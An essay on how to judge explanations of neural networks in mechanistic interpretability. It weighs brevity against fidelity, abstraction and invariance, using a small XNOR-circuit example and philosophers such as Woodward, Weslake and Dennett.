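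We can then apply the method to other groupings and see how much detail each lets us leave out.

| How we group the units | Number of values each group needs |
|---|---|
| h₁ with h₂, and h₃ with h₄ | 2 |
| h₁ with h₃, and h₂ with h₄ | 4 |
| h₁ with h₄, and h₂ with h₃ | 4 |
| All four together | 2 |

If we pair the units wrongly, we can't leave out any detail, because all four states of each pair have different effects. This is useful evidence for the circuit's grouping. But a single group of all four units needs only two values in total, so looking only for the coarsest description still gives us the vacuous cause.

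### Causal economy

Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes that an explanation of an event is better if the causes it cites make the event harder to prevent, and worse if it rules out more of the ways the world might have been. The best explanation strikes the best balance between the two.

To measure an explanation's delivery, we imagine many situations that differ slightly from the actual one and count those in which the event still happens. We then add the cited causes to every situation where they are missing and count again. The delivery is the increase in the count. For example, suppose someone puts a ball inside the rim of a bowl and it rolls to the bottom. Citing the ball's exact starting point takes much more detail than saying it started somewhere inside the rim, but makes the outcome only slightly more certain.

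Her earlier argument compared only coarse and fine descriptions of the same cause. This proposal also covers explanations that differ in whether they describe the steps between cause and effect. If an explanation is better when it answers more what-if questions, the copy is a better explanation than the circuit, because it includes the network's second hidden layer. Under causal economy, adding those steps improves an explanation only if they contribute enough to justify the added detail.

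We can apply a simplified version to the network's "yes" output for the input 1, 0, 1, 0. Franklin-Hall considers small physical changes to the world, but we can use the 16 binary inputs as the possible situations. The network outputs "yes" for eight of them.

| What the explanation cites | Inputs it rules out | "Yes" answers when we impose it | Increase | Increase divided by inputs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
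| The first pair differs | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The first hidden layer is exactly 1, 0, 1, 0 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Both pairs differ | 12 | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |
| The layer is in any state that yields "yes" | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1.00 |

Unlike Woodward's revised principle, causal economy gives us a reason to prefer coarse explanations to detailed ones, because "both pairs differ" scores higher than the exact hidden values. But the vacuous cause scores highest. Franklin-Hall says in a footnote that she set this kind of problem aside for lack of space.

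Her account lets an explanation leave out detail only by giving a range instead of an exact value, combining several quantities into one, or describing a population instead of its members. These restrictions might exclude "red, or tickled, or fed", but they seem to allow the vacuous cause. If a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the vacuous cause is just the condition that |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) is zero or less. This condition combines several quantities into one and gives a range for the result.

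### What rules out the vacuous cause?

Woodward's argument for keeping distinct variables separate is the only one of these replies that excludes the vacuous cause, but it assumes that we should start with B₁ and B₂. We could instead describe the layer with one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the state yields "yes". These variables can also take all four combinations of values, so they are distinct by Woodward's test. They also contain the same information as B₁ and B₂, because together they determine whether the second pair matches.

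If we describe the layer this way, the answer depends only on the second variable. This is the one-step circuit we considered earlier, in which one part records the first comparison but nothing uses that record. The vacuous cause is now one of the variables, and if we object that it combines two others, we are assuming that those two are more basic.

As before, we can choose between the descriptions by checking which parts of the network we can change separately. Overwriting h₁ and h₂ can change B₁ without changing B₂, but the same intervention changes both variables in the alternative description.

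So modularity, not proportionality, excludes the vacuous cause. In a trained network, we have to find the separate parts before we can use proportionality and conditional irrelevance to decide how much detail to give about each one.

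## Trading detail against fidelity in practice

Conditional irrelevance tells us which details we can leave out of an explanation at no cost. In a trained network, few details are completely irrelevant, so a shorter explanation usually gets some questions wrong. We can treat the choice as a cost to minimise:

cost(e) = bits(e) + λ × error(e).

Here bits(e) is the length of the explanation e, including its alignment map, and error(e) is its expected error on a stated set of questions. The weight λ is the number of bits we would add to remove one unit of error. If λ is 0, the best explanation is the shortest one, however wrong it is. If λ is very large, only explanations with no errors can win, and the exact copy is one of them. In between, a longer explanation is worth its extra length if

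λ > extra bits ÷ error removed.

### Who sets the weight

If we only wanted to store a network's answers compactly, λ would depend on how many answers there were, because correcting each error takes some bits. But people rarely want an explanation in order to save storage. Someone who wants a rough idea of how a network compares shapes can accept errors that a safety inspector can't.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that the other choices behind a score are correct only relative to the purpose of the research, and that a researcher could make them so that a favoured explanation wins. Researchers could state λ along with those choices, or publish the error at several sizes and let readers apply their own weight.

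*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives such figures for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 512 units in its second hidden layer, and Asiaee made smaller versions by dropping the units that varied least or by merging units. To compare a smaller version with the original, Asiaee replaced some of the remaining units' values with their values on another image, made the matching change in the original, and checked whether both predicted the same digit. Each unit had a 10% chance of replacement in the mild test and 50% in the severe one.

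| Units kept | Dropping units, mild test | Merging units, mild test | Dropping units, severe test | Merging units, severe test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49.4% | 82.4% | – | – |
| 64 | 63.3% | 92.9% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| 128 | 91.7% | 95.6% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| 256 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 68.9% | 55.9% |
| 384 | 99.7% | 98.9% | – | – |
| 512 (copy) | 100% | 100% | – | – |

In the mild test, going from 128 to 256 units by the dropping method removes 7.3 percentage points of error, at about 18 units per point. Going from 256 to 384 removes only 0.7 points, at about 183 units per point. Someone willing to add 50 units per point should therefore stop at 256. But the same 256-unit network scores only 68.9% in the severe test, so its fidelity depends heavily on how much we disturb it. (The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because we can only replace the values of units that a version still has.)

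Asiaee also tested parts of GPT-2 small on sentences about two people. Restoring three attention heads in a disrupted run recovered 96.4% of the original behaviour on average, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. The ten extra heads added less than one percentage point, about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

### Four grains of the small network

The network with thirteen variables lets us compare explanations without any sampling error. We have already seen the copy and the XNOR circuit. Between them is a model with only two intermediate quantities, the differences a and b within the two pairs, and the rule

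y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

This model gives the network's exact output for all real inputs. It also predicts what happens when we transplant h₁ and h₂ together, because their sum is a. But it has no variables for the second hidden layer, so unlike the copy it can't predict the effect of holding k₁ at 0. The coarsest model always answers "yes".

The table shows how often each model gives the same answer as the network when every input in the range is equally likely.

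| Model | Bits, including the map | Inputs of 0 or 1 | Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | Real numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 72 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a and b | About 38 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XNOR circuit | 52 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 50% | 82% | 99.3% |

If our language has absolute values built in, the model with a and b takes 22 bits for its 11 weights and 16 bits for its map. It is then shorter and more accurate than the circuit, though such small differences in length depend on the language. The circuit clearly keeps less detail about each pair. On whole numbers from 0 to 9, a can take ten values and B₁ only two, but our formula for length doesn't count this difference.

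The last column contains a surprise, since the circuit does no better than a model that ignores its input. To check the figure, recall that the network answers "no" only when one difference is more than 199 times the other. If we draw two numbers evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that they differ by less than t is 2t − t², and the density of the difference is 2(1 − t). The probability of a "no" is therefore

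2 × ∫₀¹ 2(1 − t)(2t/199 − t²/199²) dt = 4/597 − 1/118,803 ≈ 0.0067.

The network outputs "yes" for the other 99.33% of inputs, and the circuit does so for all of them. The circuit returns "no" only when exactly one pair matches, and two random real numbers have zero probability of matching exactly.

On these inputs, the circuit's 51 extra bits remove no error, so they aren't justified at any value of λ. On inputs of 0 and 1, they remove an error of 0.5, so they are justified if λ is above 102.

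Even rounding changes the result. If we round the random inputs down to one decimal place, a tenth of the pairs match. Multiplying all the inputs by ten doesn't change the network's answers, so the scores are the same as for whole numbers from 0 to 9. The circuit now agrees with the network every time, while the constant answer agrees only 82% of the time.

The circuit is an explanation of how the network responds to matches, so a test without matches can't show whether it is right. We could instead make exactly one pair match in half of the test inputs and draw the other half as before. The circuit would then score 99.7% and the constant answer 49.7%. This test compares the two models better, but its average no longer measures how often they would fail on ordinary inputs. We need the averages from both tests, and we should always include a trivial model for comparison.

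### Average error and worst-case error

An average can also hide how large the errors are. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version of abstraction called approximate transformation. It requires a distance measure between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that turns the distances into one score. The simpler model is an approximate abstraction if the score meets a chosen cutoff.

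In their example, a detailed model adds whole numbers, while a simpler one handles only multiples of ten. Suppose we round each number down to a multiple of ten before giving it to the simpler model, so that 17 and 25 become 10 and 20. The simpler model gives 30, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The simpler model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45 of 100 combinations, and it is correct otherwise. Its average error is therefore 4.5, although each individual error is either 0 or 10.

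The alternative is to use the largest error, which Geiger and colleagues say Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in their 2019 work on approximate abstraction. In the addition example, the largest error is 10. Adding easy cases can't lower it, because it doesn't depend on how often each intervention occurs. But a single odd case can determine the whole score, so the result still depends on which interventions we allow.

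On whole numbers from 0 to 9, the worst-case error in yes-or-no answers is 0 for the circuit and 1 for the constant answer. On all real inputs from 0 to 1, the worst-case error is 1 for both, because each is wrong somewhere. For yes-or-no answers, a worst-case score shows only whether there are any errors.

Comparing numerical outputs might give a more informative score, but only if the measure of distance reflects which differences matter. Here the important difference is whether the network's output y is above zero. For inputs from 0 to 1, y is never above 0.01, so a model that always outputs 0 has a worst-case error of only 0.01, even though it gets every "no" wrong.

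### Accuracy and coverage

Another way to avoid errors is to limit an explanation to the inputs on which it works. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) measured this coverage for networks that judge how one sentence relates logically to another. It linked two of its 1,000 examples if interchange interventions between them worked in both directions. It then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other, since the high-level model holds without exception on such a group.

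Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this measure too rigid, because a single failed intervention excludes an example. But they also find partial scores hard to interpret. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the high-level model might be mostly right or completely misleading.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested what each layer had computed so far. Up to layer 4, causal models that keep the three numbers separate fitted well. By layer 11, only a model that stores the total fitted. In between, several models fitted partly, including one that adds the first two numbers before the third. The model that stores only the total had perfect IIA at every layer because, like the vacuous cause, it leaves out the steps we want to explain.

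Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs have different explanations. For example, a combined model might add the first two numbers first on some inputs and the last two first on others. Any remaining inputs go to the trivial model. They define the strength of an explanation as

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs).

They set a minimum IIA and assigned as many inputs as they could to non-trivial models, instead of choosing a weight λ. They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, which involves working out whether formulas such as "not (not X and Y)" are true.

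| Models used for the logic task | Strength at an IIA of 100% |
|---|---|
| Single models | 50% or less |
| A combination using the first input before and after its own "not" is applied | 75% |
| The best combination reported | 88% |

When the required IIA was only 80%, every model reached full strength, so combining models no longer helped. On the addition task too, combinations helped mainly when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%.

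These combinations show that a network may use different intermediate steps on different inputs. But the search only lists which inputs belong to which model, and we would need a rule for assigning them to apply the explanation to a new input. With two models and the trivial one, the list can take up to 101 bits for the 64 logic inputs, while a list of the correct answers takes 64 bits. A table of answers doesn't predict interventions, so it can't replace the combined model, but the comparison shows that strength leaves out a substantial amount of the information needed to specify that model.

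For the small network, the rule is that the circuit applies unless both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. With this restriction, the circuit makes no errors on real inputs and covers 99.3% of inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Coverage alone would still be misleading, since the constant answer has the same coverage on those inputs.

### A close match that loses what matters

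*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can match a network closely and still lose what makes the network useful. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and, for comparison, another directly to the real costs. The scores are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for.

| Model | What we compare its predictions with | R² |
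|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | The network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network | Real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to real costs | Real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | Real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicts real costs worse than a linear model built without using the network.

This is possible because the surrogate's departures from the network can add to the network's own errors. The network leaves 13% of the variation in costs unexplained, and the surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. If the predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the typical errors are √0.13 ≈ 0.36 and √0.08 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations of cost. In the worst case they add up to 0.64, which would reduce the surrogate's R² for costs to 1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59.

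Eshbaugh found a different pattern with a network that predicts California house prices, trained on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth. But its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29. A single fidelity score for all three groups would have hidden this drop, and even separate scores wouldn't have shown where the network itself became unreliable.

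If we only want to explain the network, the surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes rather than do better on the task. Eshbaugh's results are a problem for using a faithful surrogate to explain why the network performs well, because the 8% it misses may contain the reason. The experiments also compare only inputs and outputs, so we don't know how the surrogates would score on interventions inside the network.

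### Rare failures behind a high average

The missing few per cent may matter even more in large language models. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, discusses how much of a model's performance an explanation should recover. A common method is to replace part of a model with the explanation of that part, and compare the result with replacing the part with its average output.

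One participant objects that this scale makes explanations look too good. On this scale, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, so an explanation could recover that much without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 small. The participant roughly estimates that recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

Another participant replies that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. Some of the loss might also come from the replacement itself, which puts the rest of the model in an unusual state. The first participant sees no reason to assume this, because the explanation might just be wrong.

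I think the average score is less useful if the important differences are concentrated in a few cases, whichever participant is right about the 98%. An explanation could score 99% and miss all of those cases, or score 90% and include them. It would be better to find them and test them separately. The participant who defends lower standards also accepts that some claims need a much higher score. For example, we might need something like 99.9% to show that a model contains no deceptive feature by listing all its features.

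The dialogue also gives an example of how fidelity can fall when an explanation becomes more specific. One attention head in GPT-2 small mostly prevents the model from repeating earlier words. Researchers recovered 77% of the head's effect on performance by keeping only this general kind of behaviour, but just 30% to 40% with a more specific account of how the head does it.

Random tests often miss rare failures. The circuit disagrees with the small network on 0.67% of inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If we test 100 such inputs, there is a 51% chance that we see no disagreement and give the circuit a perfect score. The constant answer would also get a perfect score on those inputs. If a failure occurs once in a million cases, 10,000 random tests would miss it 99% of the time.

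As a rule of thumb, if n random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, we would need about three million successful tests.

### Guarantees for fidelity scores

Researchers often report a score from a few thousand tests without saying how uncertain it is. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. After n independent tests, the true average lies within

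√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.019.

This margin is valid only if we decide on the number of tests in advance. Asiaee points out that researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. One solution is a confidence sequence, a series of margins that all hold at once with 95% confidence, so we can stop whenever we like. The simplest version has a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 tests. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

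Even a copy of a network needs some testing if we don't assume it is a copy. With the efficient method, it took 64 tests to establish that the unchanged digit network had a fidelity of at least 90%, and 125 to establish 95%. The version that kept only 256 units also took 64 tests to establish 90% in the mild test. In the severe test, none of the smaller networks that Asiaee tried reached 90%.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers look for failures without distorting the average. They draw some tests from the original distribution and others from wherever they expect failures. They then weight each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the combined one.

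For the small network, suppose we draw half of the test inputs uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other half only from cases where one difference is more than 199 times the other. The circuit then fails about half the time. We count each failure as 0.0133 of a normal test, and 0.503 × 0.0133 gives the correct failure rate of 0.67%.

In Asiaee's comparison, sampling based on past failures needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 70% took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with sampling based on past failures. Showing that a good explanation had a fidelity above 90% took 1,217 and 3,800. The poor explanation failed on nearly half of all tests, so there was little to gain from searching for failures. The small-network example suggests that a search could help much more when failures are rare and we have some idea where to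 look.

These guarantees apply only to the average over the chosen questions. Asiaee says they don't show whether we chose the right measure or whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. On real inputs from 0 to 1, we could certify the constant answer at 99% in the same way as the circuit.

A mathematical proof can cover every case, and Asiaee describes formal verification, including work by Gross and colleagues from 2024, as a complement to statistical testing. The small network shows how the length of a proof affects what it guarantees. To prove that the circuit matches the network on whole numbers from 0 to 9, we can divide the 10,000 inputs into cases:

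| Cases the proof covers | Agreement it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Both pairs match | 1% |
| Both pairs match, or exactly one does | 19% |
| All cases, including those where both pairs differ | 100% |

If we stop the proof early, it is shorter but guarantees less, even though the true agreement is 100% wherever we stop. To prove the last case, we only need to add that the differences lie between 1 and 9, so neither can be more than 199 times the other. The complete proof hardly gets longer if we allow whole numbers from 0 to 199, but checking every input would then take 1.6 billion runs.

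In larger networks, short proofs can give much looser bounds, like the one Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition. Someone who needs a worst-case bound can rely only on what the proof establishes, though an explanation with a loose bound may still be correct.

### What an explanation should report

Anyone who publishes an explanation should report its scope, its size, its error and where the errors fall. The scope includes the inputs and interventions, and how likely each was in the tests. The size should include the alignment map and any list of exceptions. They should report the error with a trivial model's score for comparison, and with a margin of uncertainty if they estimated the error from a sample.

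When researchers have trained the map, they should also report the comparison with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this comparison doesn't require many random networks. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the probability that this happened by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The paper also recommends reporting the lowest error that any admissible explanation achieves. If even the best linear map or the best circuit has a high error, the problem may be the type of explanation rather than the particular map or circuit.

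Here is what such a report might contain for the XNOR circuit:

| Item | XNOR circuit |
|---|---|
| Scope | Real-valued inputs, and transplants of h₁ with h₂ or h₃ with h₄ on inputs of 0 and 1; nothing about the second hidden layer |
| Size | 52 bits, including 22 for the map |
| Error on the 4,608 interchange interventions | 0, compared with 50% for always answering "yes" |
| Error on inputs drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67%, the same as for always answering "yes" |
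| Where the errors fall | Both pairs differ, and one difference is more than 199 times the other |

The last row matters most to someone looking for the network's mistakes. The correct answer is "yes" whenever both pairs differ, so the circuit mispredicts the network on exactly the inputs where the network gets the task wrong. Someone using the circuit to find these mistakes would therefore miss all of them.

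## Whether explanatory value depends on who uses the explanation

How much error we should accept for a shorter explanation depends on what someone wants it for. The preference for short explanations might itself depend on people. The main complaint about the exact copy was that we would still have to find the patterns in it ourselves, and a reader with enough memory and speed could do that easily. This suggests an argument:

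1. The copy correctly answers every what-if question about the network.
2. It seems a poor explanation only because people can't hold it in mind or work through it.
3. Limits on memory and speed are facts about people, not about the network.
4. Therefore, the value of compression is a fact about readers, not about networks.

We can test this by imagining a reader who can store any file and finish any calculation instantly. If we give this reader the small network's 36 weights, they know the outcome of every intervention, and they know that the network's answer depends on the first hidden layer only through two sums. If we then give them the XNOR circuit, they can't answer any question they couldn't answer before.

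Suppose the same reader gets a second network of the same shape, whose 36 weights are random 32-bit numbers. The reader can answer every question about this network too, but almost certainly no exact description of it is much shorter than the weights. Only the first network has a pattern to find, and that doesn't depend on who the reader is.

So the conclusion conflates whether a network can be compressed with whether a reader needs the compressed version. Compressibility is a property of the network, apart from some dependence on the description language. The argument supports only the claim that the need for compression depends on the reader. It leaves open whether a short description is a better explanation even for a reader who could do without it.

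### Dennett's Martians

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* includes a passage in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who are superb physicists. They look at a stock exchange and see only subatomic particles. They can predict, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating the brokers as having beliefs or desires. Dennett thinks the Martians would still be missing something.

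They miss a pattern. A broker can place the same order by phone or in writing. The particles move very differently in each case, but the effect on the share price is the same. Someone who predicts only the movements that actually occur may not notice that other movements would have had the same result. Similarly, someone could know that the small network's first hidden layer is 1, 0, 1, 0 and that the answer is "yes" without noticing that 0, 1, 1, 0 also gives "yes".

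Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) links the reality of patterns to compression. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some groups of cells keep their shape as they travel across the grid. We can predict the grid in fewer bits by following these groups than by listing every cell at every step, and that is a mathematical fact about the grid.

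*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* discusses the worry that if we need to think about beliefs to predict people, and imagined Martians don't, then people have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martians. Dennett answers that the Martians couldn't explain some patterns without psychology.

That answer works only if the Martians stop at predicting what actually happens. They could also calculate what would happen under every other arrangement of the particles, and group the arrangements that lead to the same price. They would then have the pattern, even though they never needed it to make a prediction. Our unlimited reader does the same with the copy.

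A pattern can also be real without explaining much. The parity rule for the small network describes a pattern as real as the one in the circuit, but it doesn't describe the comparison of pairs. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* criticises the tests that Dennett and the philosophers Ladyman and Ross use to pick out real patterns, and argues that every pattern in data is evidence of some structure in the world. If that is right, we can't choose between the parity rule and the circuit by asking which pattern is real.

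### Explanations that exist and explanations that someone has produced

Woodward distinguishes between an explanation that exists in principle and one that someone has actually exhibited. To exhibit an explanation is to set out how the outcome depends on its causes, in a form that lets us see the dependence. In physics, this usually means writing down equations and solving them. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows in principle from particle physics, pointing this out doesn't explain a fall in share prices.

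Woodward holds that this difference is objective, even though human limits affect which explanations people manage to exhibit. He compares it to the difference between correctly claiming that a mathematical proof exists and producing the proof. Our abilities influence which proofs we produce, but they don't determine whether a written proof is valid. He even allows that someone could exhibit a derivation that no human can follow.

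This lets us object to the copy without referring to anyone's memory. The derivation with a and b shows that the answer depends on the first hidden layer through two sums, while the 36 weights only imply it.

Our unlimited reader could write out that derivation without effort, so for this reader the two kinds of explanation hardly differ. Woodward would reply that we shouldn't judge standards of explanation by such a reader. He has no strong intuition about whether explaining financial markets with particle physics, if we somehow could, would be better than using economics, because he has no clear idea what it would involve. His critics object that his standards would favour the explanation from physics. He answers that this explanation might also predict better and have fewer adjustable numbers, and nobody concludes that we should stop valuing those things.

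This defence is weaker for neural networks than for stock markets, because we can actually produce the detailed derivation for a network. We wrote out an explanation that mentioned every unit when we calculated the output for the input 1, 0, 1, 0 layer by layer, and a computer can print the equivalent for a language model. Conditional irrelevance makes a coarse explanation only as good as a detailed one, so Woodward gives us little reason to rank the circuit above the full calculation when explaining a single answer.

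His distinction matters more when the question is general, because calculations for single inputs don't show a general pattern until someone compares them. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to print all the calculations.

### Better for any reader

Weslake (2010) argues in *Explanatory Depth* that high-level explanations can be better for reasons unrelated to human limits. Franklin-Hall expects a theory of explanation to accommodate this view.

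Weslake first rejects a tempting defence of this view. When a gas expands into a larger container, we can explain its new pressure using the ideal gas law or by following some 6 × 10²³ molecules. The laws that govern the molecules already imply what the pressure would have been at another temperature, so the gas law can't be defended on the grounds that it tells us something the molecular account leaves out. Weslake also thinks it is irrelevant that the gas law is simpler, easier to understand or better at capturing patterns, and so doesn't count brevity as an explanatory virtue.

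He instead proposes the virtue of abstraction, the range of possible situations to which a whole explanation applies. The molecular account specifies exact positions and speeds, so it applies to only one kind of situation. The gas law applies to that kind of situation and to countless other arrangements of the molecules. We can compare the two ranges without measuring them because the gas law's range contains the molecular account's.

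The circuit is more abstract than the copy in the same way, as it was by Imbert's measure of strict invariance. Even the unlimited reader should accept this as a reason to prefer the circuit.

Even if the copy were extended with an "or" for every other set of weights that the circuit fits, the circuit would be more abstract. It also fits systems that aren't neural networks, such as three people who compare cards and pass on the results. Weslake argues similarly that the gas law covers more possibilities than a list of all the molecular arrangements that give the right pressure, because the law would hold whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics. If a high-level explanation covered no more possibilities than such a list, Weslake would accept that the list explained equally well.

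Woodward doubts that the mere possibility of a world where little men push molecules around so that the gas law holds makes the law a deeper explanation of real gases. He thinks it matters instead that certain details make no difference to real gases. Likewise, the circuit explains the small network because the network's answer is the same whichever of h₁ and h₂ is 1, and the example of the three people with cards doesn't improve that explanation.

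Abstraction also has to be balanced against something else, because the most abstract model of the network is vacuous. Weslake would balance it against the range of what-if questions an explanation lets us answer, which is small for the vacuous model. But he doesn't say how to weigh the two.

### Explanations as tools

Pragmatists expect the best explanation to vary with the user. Potochnik (2010), a philosopher of science, ties explanation closely to understanding and to its role in communication. In one of her examples, which Weslake discusses, biologists can explain how a trait evolved by citing either genes or the observable traits of organisms. Neither explanation is simply more abstract than the other, because each leaves out something the other includes.

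In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", which assumes that there is one correct way to divide a network. In biology, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

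*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers can choose different questions, admissible surrogates and error measures, but argues that once they have chosen, there is an objective answer to which surrogate has the lowest error.

Explanatory value can depend on a reader's purpose even when the reader has unlimited memory and speed. Such a reader might want to know why the network answered "yes" to 1, 0, 1, 0, or how the numerical output varies with the size of the differences. The circuit suits the first question, and the model with a and b suits the second. Woodward accepts this kind of dependence, since any theory of explanation has to start from something that someone wants to explain.

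But our purposes don't decide everything. Whatever our purpose, we can leave out detail by grouping h₁ with h₂ but not by grouping h₁ with h₃. Williams and colleagues could accept this, since they want decompositions to support intervention, but accepting it means that a good decomposition must reflect something in the network.

### What human readers look for

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, ask why people value causal claims that hold in many circumstances. They build on the psychological theory of "explanation for export", which holds that a main function of explanations is to identify relationships we can use again in other situations. They argue that a claim can be useful in this way for two reasons.

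Causal claims can differ in breadth, or how widely they hold. Pregnancy and smoking can both cause a blockage in the lungs by causing thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The claim that thrombosis causes these blockages therefore holds more widely than the claim that pregnancy does, and a doctor can apply it without knowing how the clot arose. Causal claims can also differ in guidance, or how well they state the conditions under which they hold. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" gives less guidance than "high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease", because high-density cholesterol is largely harmless.

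A broader explanation can be a worse guide to action. Suppose a treatment usually works for people with one variant of a gene, but among people with another variant it cures some and harms others. The claim that the treatment leads to recovery covers more of the successes, but a claim limited to the first variant is safer to act on. Blanchard and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether we care more about gaining benefits or avoiding harm.

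A similar conflict arises with the small network. The plain circuit fits many networks. If we add the exception for very unequal differences, we can use the explanation to judge when to rely on it, but it then fits only networks with the same limit of 199.

The paper's argument is mainly conceptual, but it cites some experimental evidence. When two causal relationships are equally strong on average, people tend to prefer explanations that use the one that holds in every part of a population to explanations that use the one that holds only in some parts.

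People need claims that carry over to new cases because they lack information about those cases, and extra memory wouldn't supply that information. The preference for such claims is therefore not another human weakness, though it could easily look like one.

The number of parts we can follow at once is a better example of a purely human limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate models with only a handful of interacting components, and recommends considering this limit when deciding which explanations to allow. The circuit's three gates should be manageable, and the copy's nine units might be. But the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text.

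### When the reader is an AI system

An AI system that interprets other networks and doesn't have to explain its findings to anyone could keep track of far more parts than a person can, but it isn't the unlimited reader. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The system can't try them all to find out whether a language model ever behaves in a certain way on such texts. It needs a shortcut, just as we needed the two sums to reduce 4,608 interventions to four cases.

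This reader still needs compression, but the explanation can be longer than a paragraph, which Hendrycks and Hiscott assume is the limit for people. Even an explanation that would fill a library might be usable.

A computer also needs the explanation to be modular, because with a few hundred gates, a joint table of every combination of interventions would be too large for any computer to store. However, the explanation could have many parts, and they wouldn't need to correspond to anything people have a word for. For example, a computer could easily read and change a variable that is a weighted sum of a thousand units, which people would find awkward to work with.

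Of the explanatory virtues, invariance is the hardest to replace with computing power. As the small network example showed, even a reader with unlimited computing power couldn't predict the effects of further training from the weights alone. An AI system that checks a model before release faces the same problem if it has to judge how the next version will behave.

Human limits matter again once people have to act on the AI system's findings. If the system presents a derivation that nobody can follow, Woodward would count that as an explanation, but the people who rely on it would be like the investor with the stock-picking oracle. A proof that a short program can check would give them good reason to believe the conclusion, but they might still not understand why it was true.

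Researchers could test these predictions about AI readers. They could give an AI system several explanations of the same network that differ in length and in how they divide the network into parts, then measure how well the system predicts the effects of new interventions with each one. If the system did equally well with a short explanation and one too long for people to use, the short one's advantage would come from the limits of human readers.

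### If prediction and control are enough

Some people will feel that we are expecting too much of explanations here, since an accurate surrogate may be all we need if we only want to predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a view of this kind, "pragmatic engineering", which judges explanations by how useful they are on concrete tasks.

There are good reasons to hold this view. We can run the copy to find out what happens when we hold k₁ at 0, and no explanation will give a more reliable answer. Even controlling a network doesn't always require understanding it. Someone who only wanted to change how a language model completes emoticons would have gained nothing from the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, since ordinary fine-tuning worked better than their hand edit.

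*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this approach but argues that tests of usefulness also need margins of error and comparisons with random networks.

Whether the copy is enough depends on what we want to predict and control. If we have a particular input or intervention in mind, we can simply try it on the copy. But to predict what the network does on more inputs than anyone can run, or how a retrained version will behave, we need compression and invariance. Someone who holds the deflationary view can accept this and value both for the predictions they make possible.

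Deflationists would still disagree with Weslake about the unlimited reader. Weslake would say that the circuit remains a better explanation in one respect, because it is more abstract. Deflationists would reply that this reader has no use for the circuit, so it has no further value. Both sides expect the same result from every intervention on the network, so no experiment on it could settle the disagreement.
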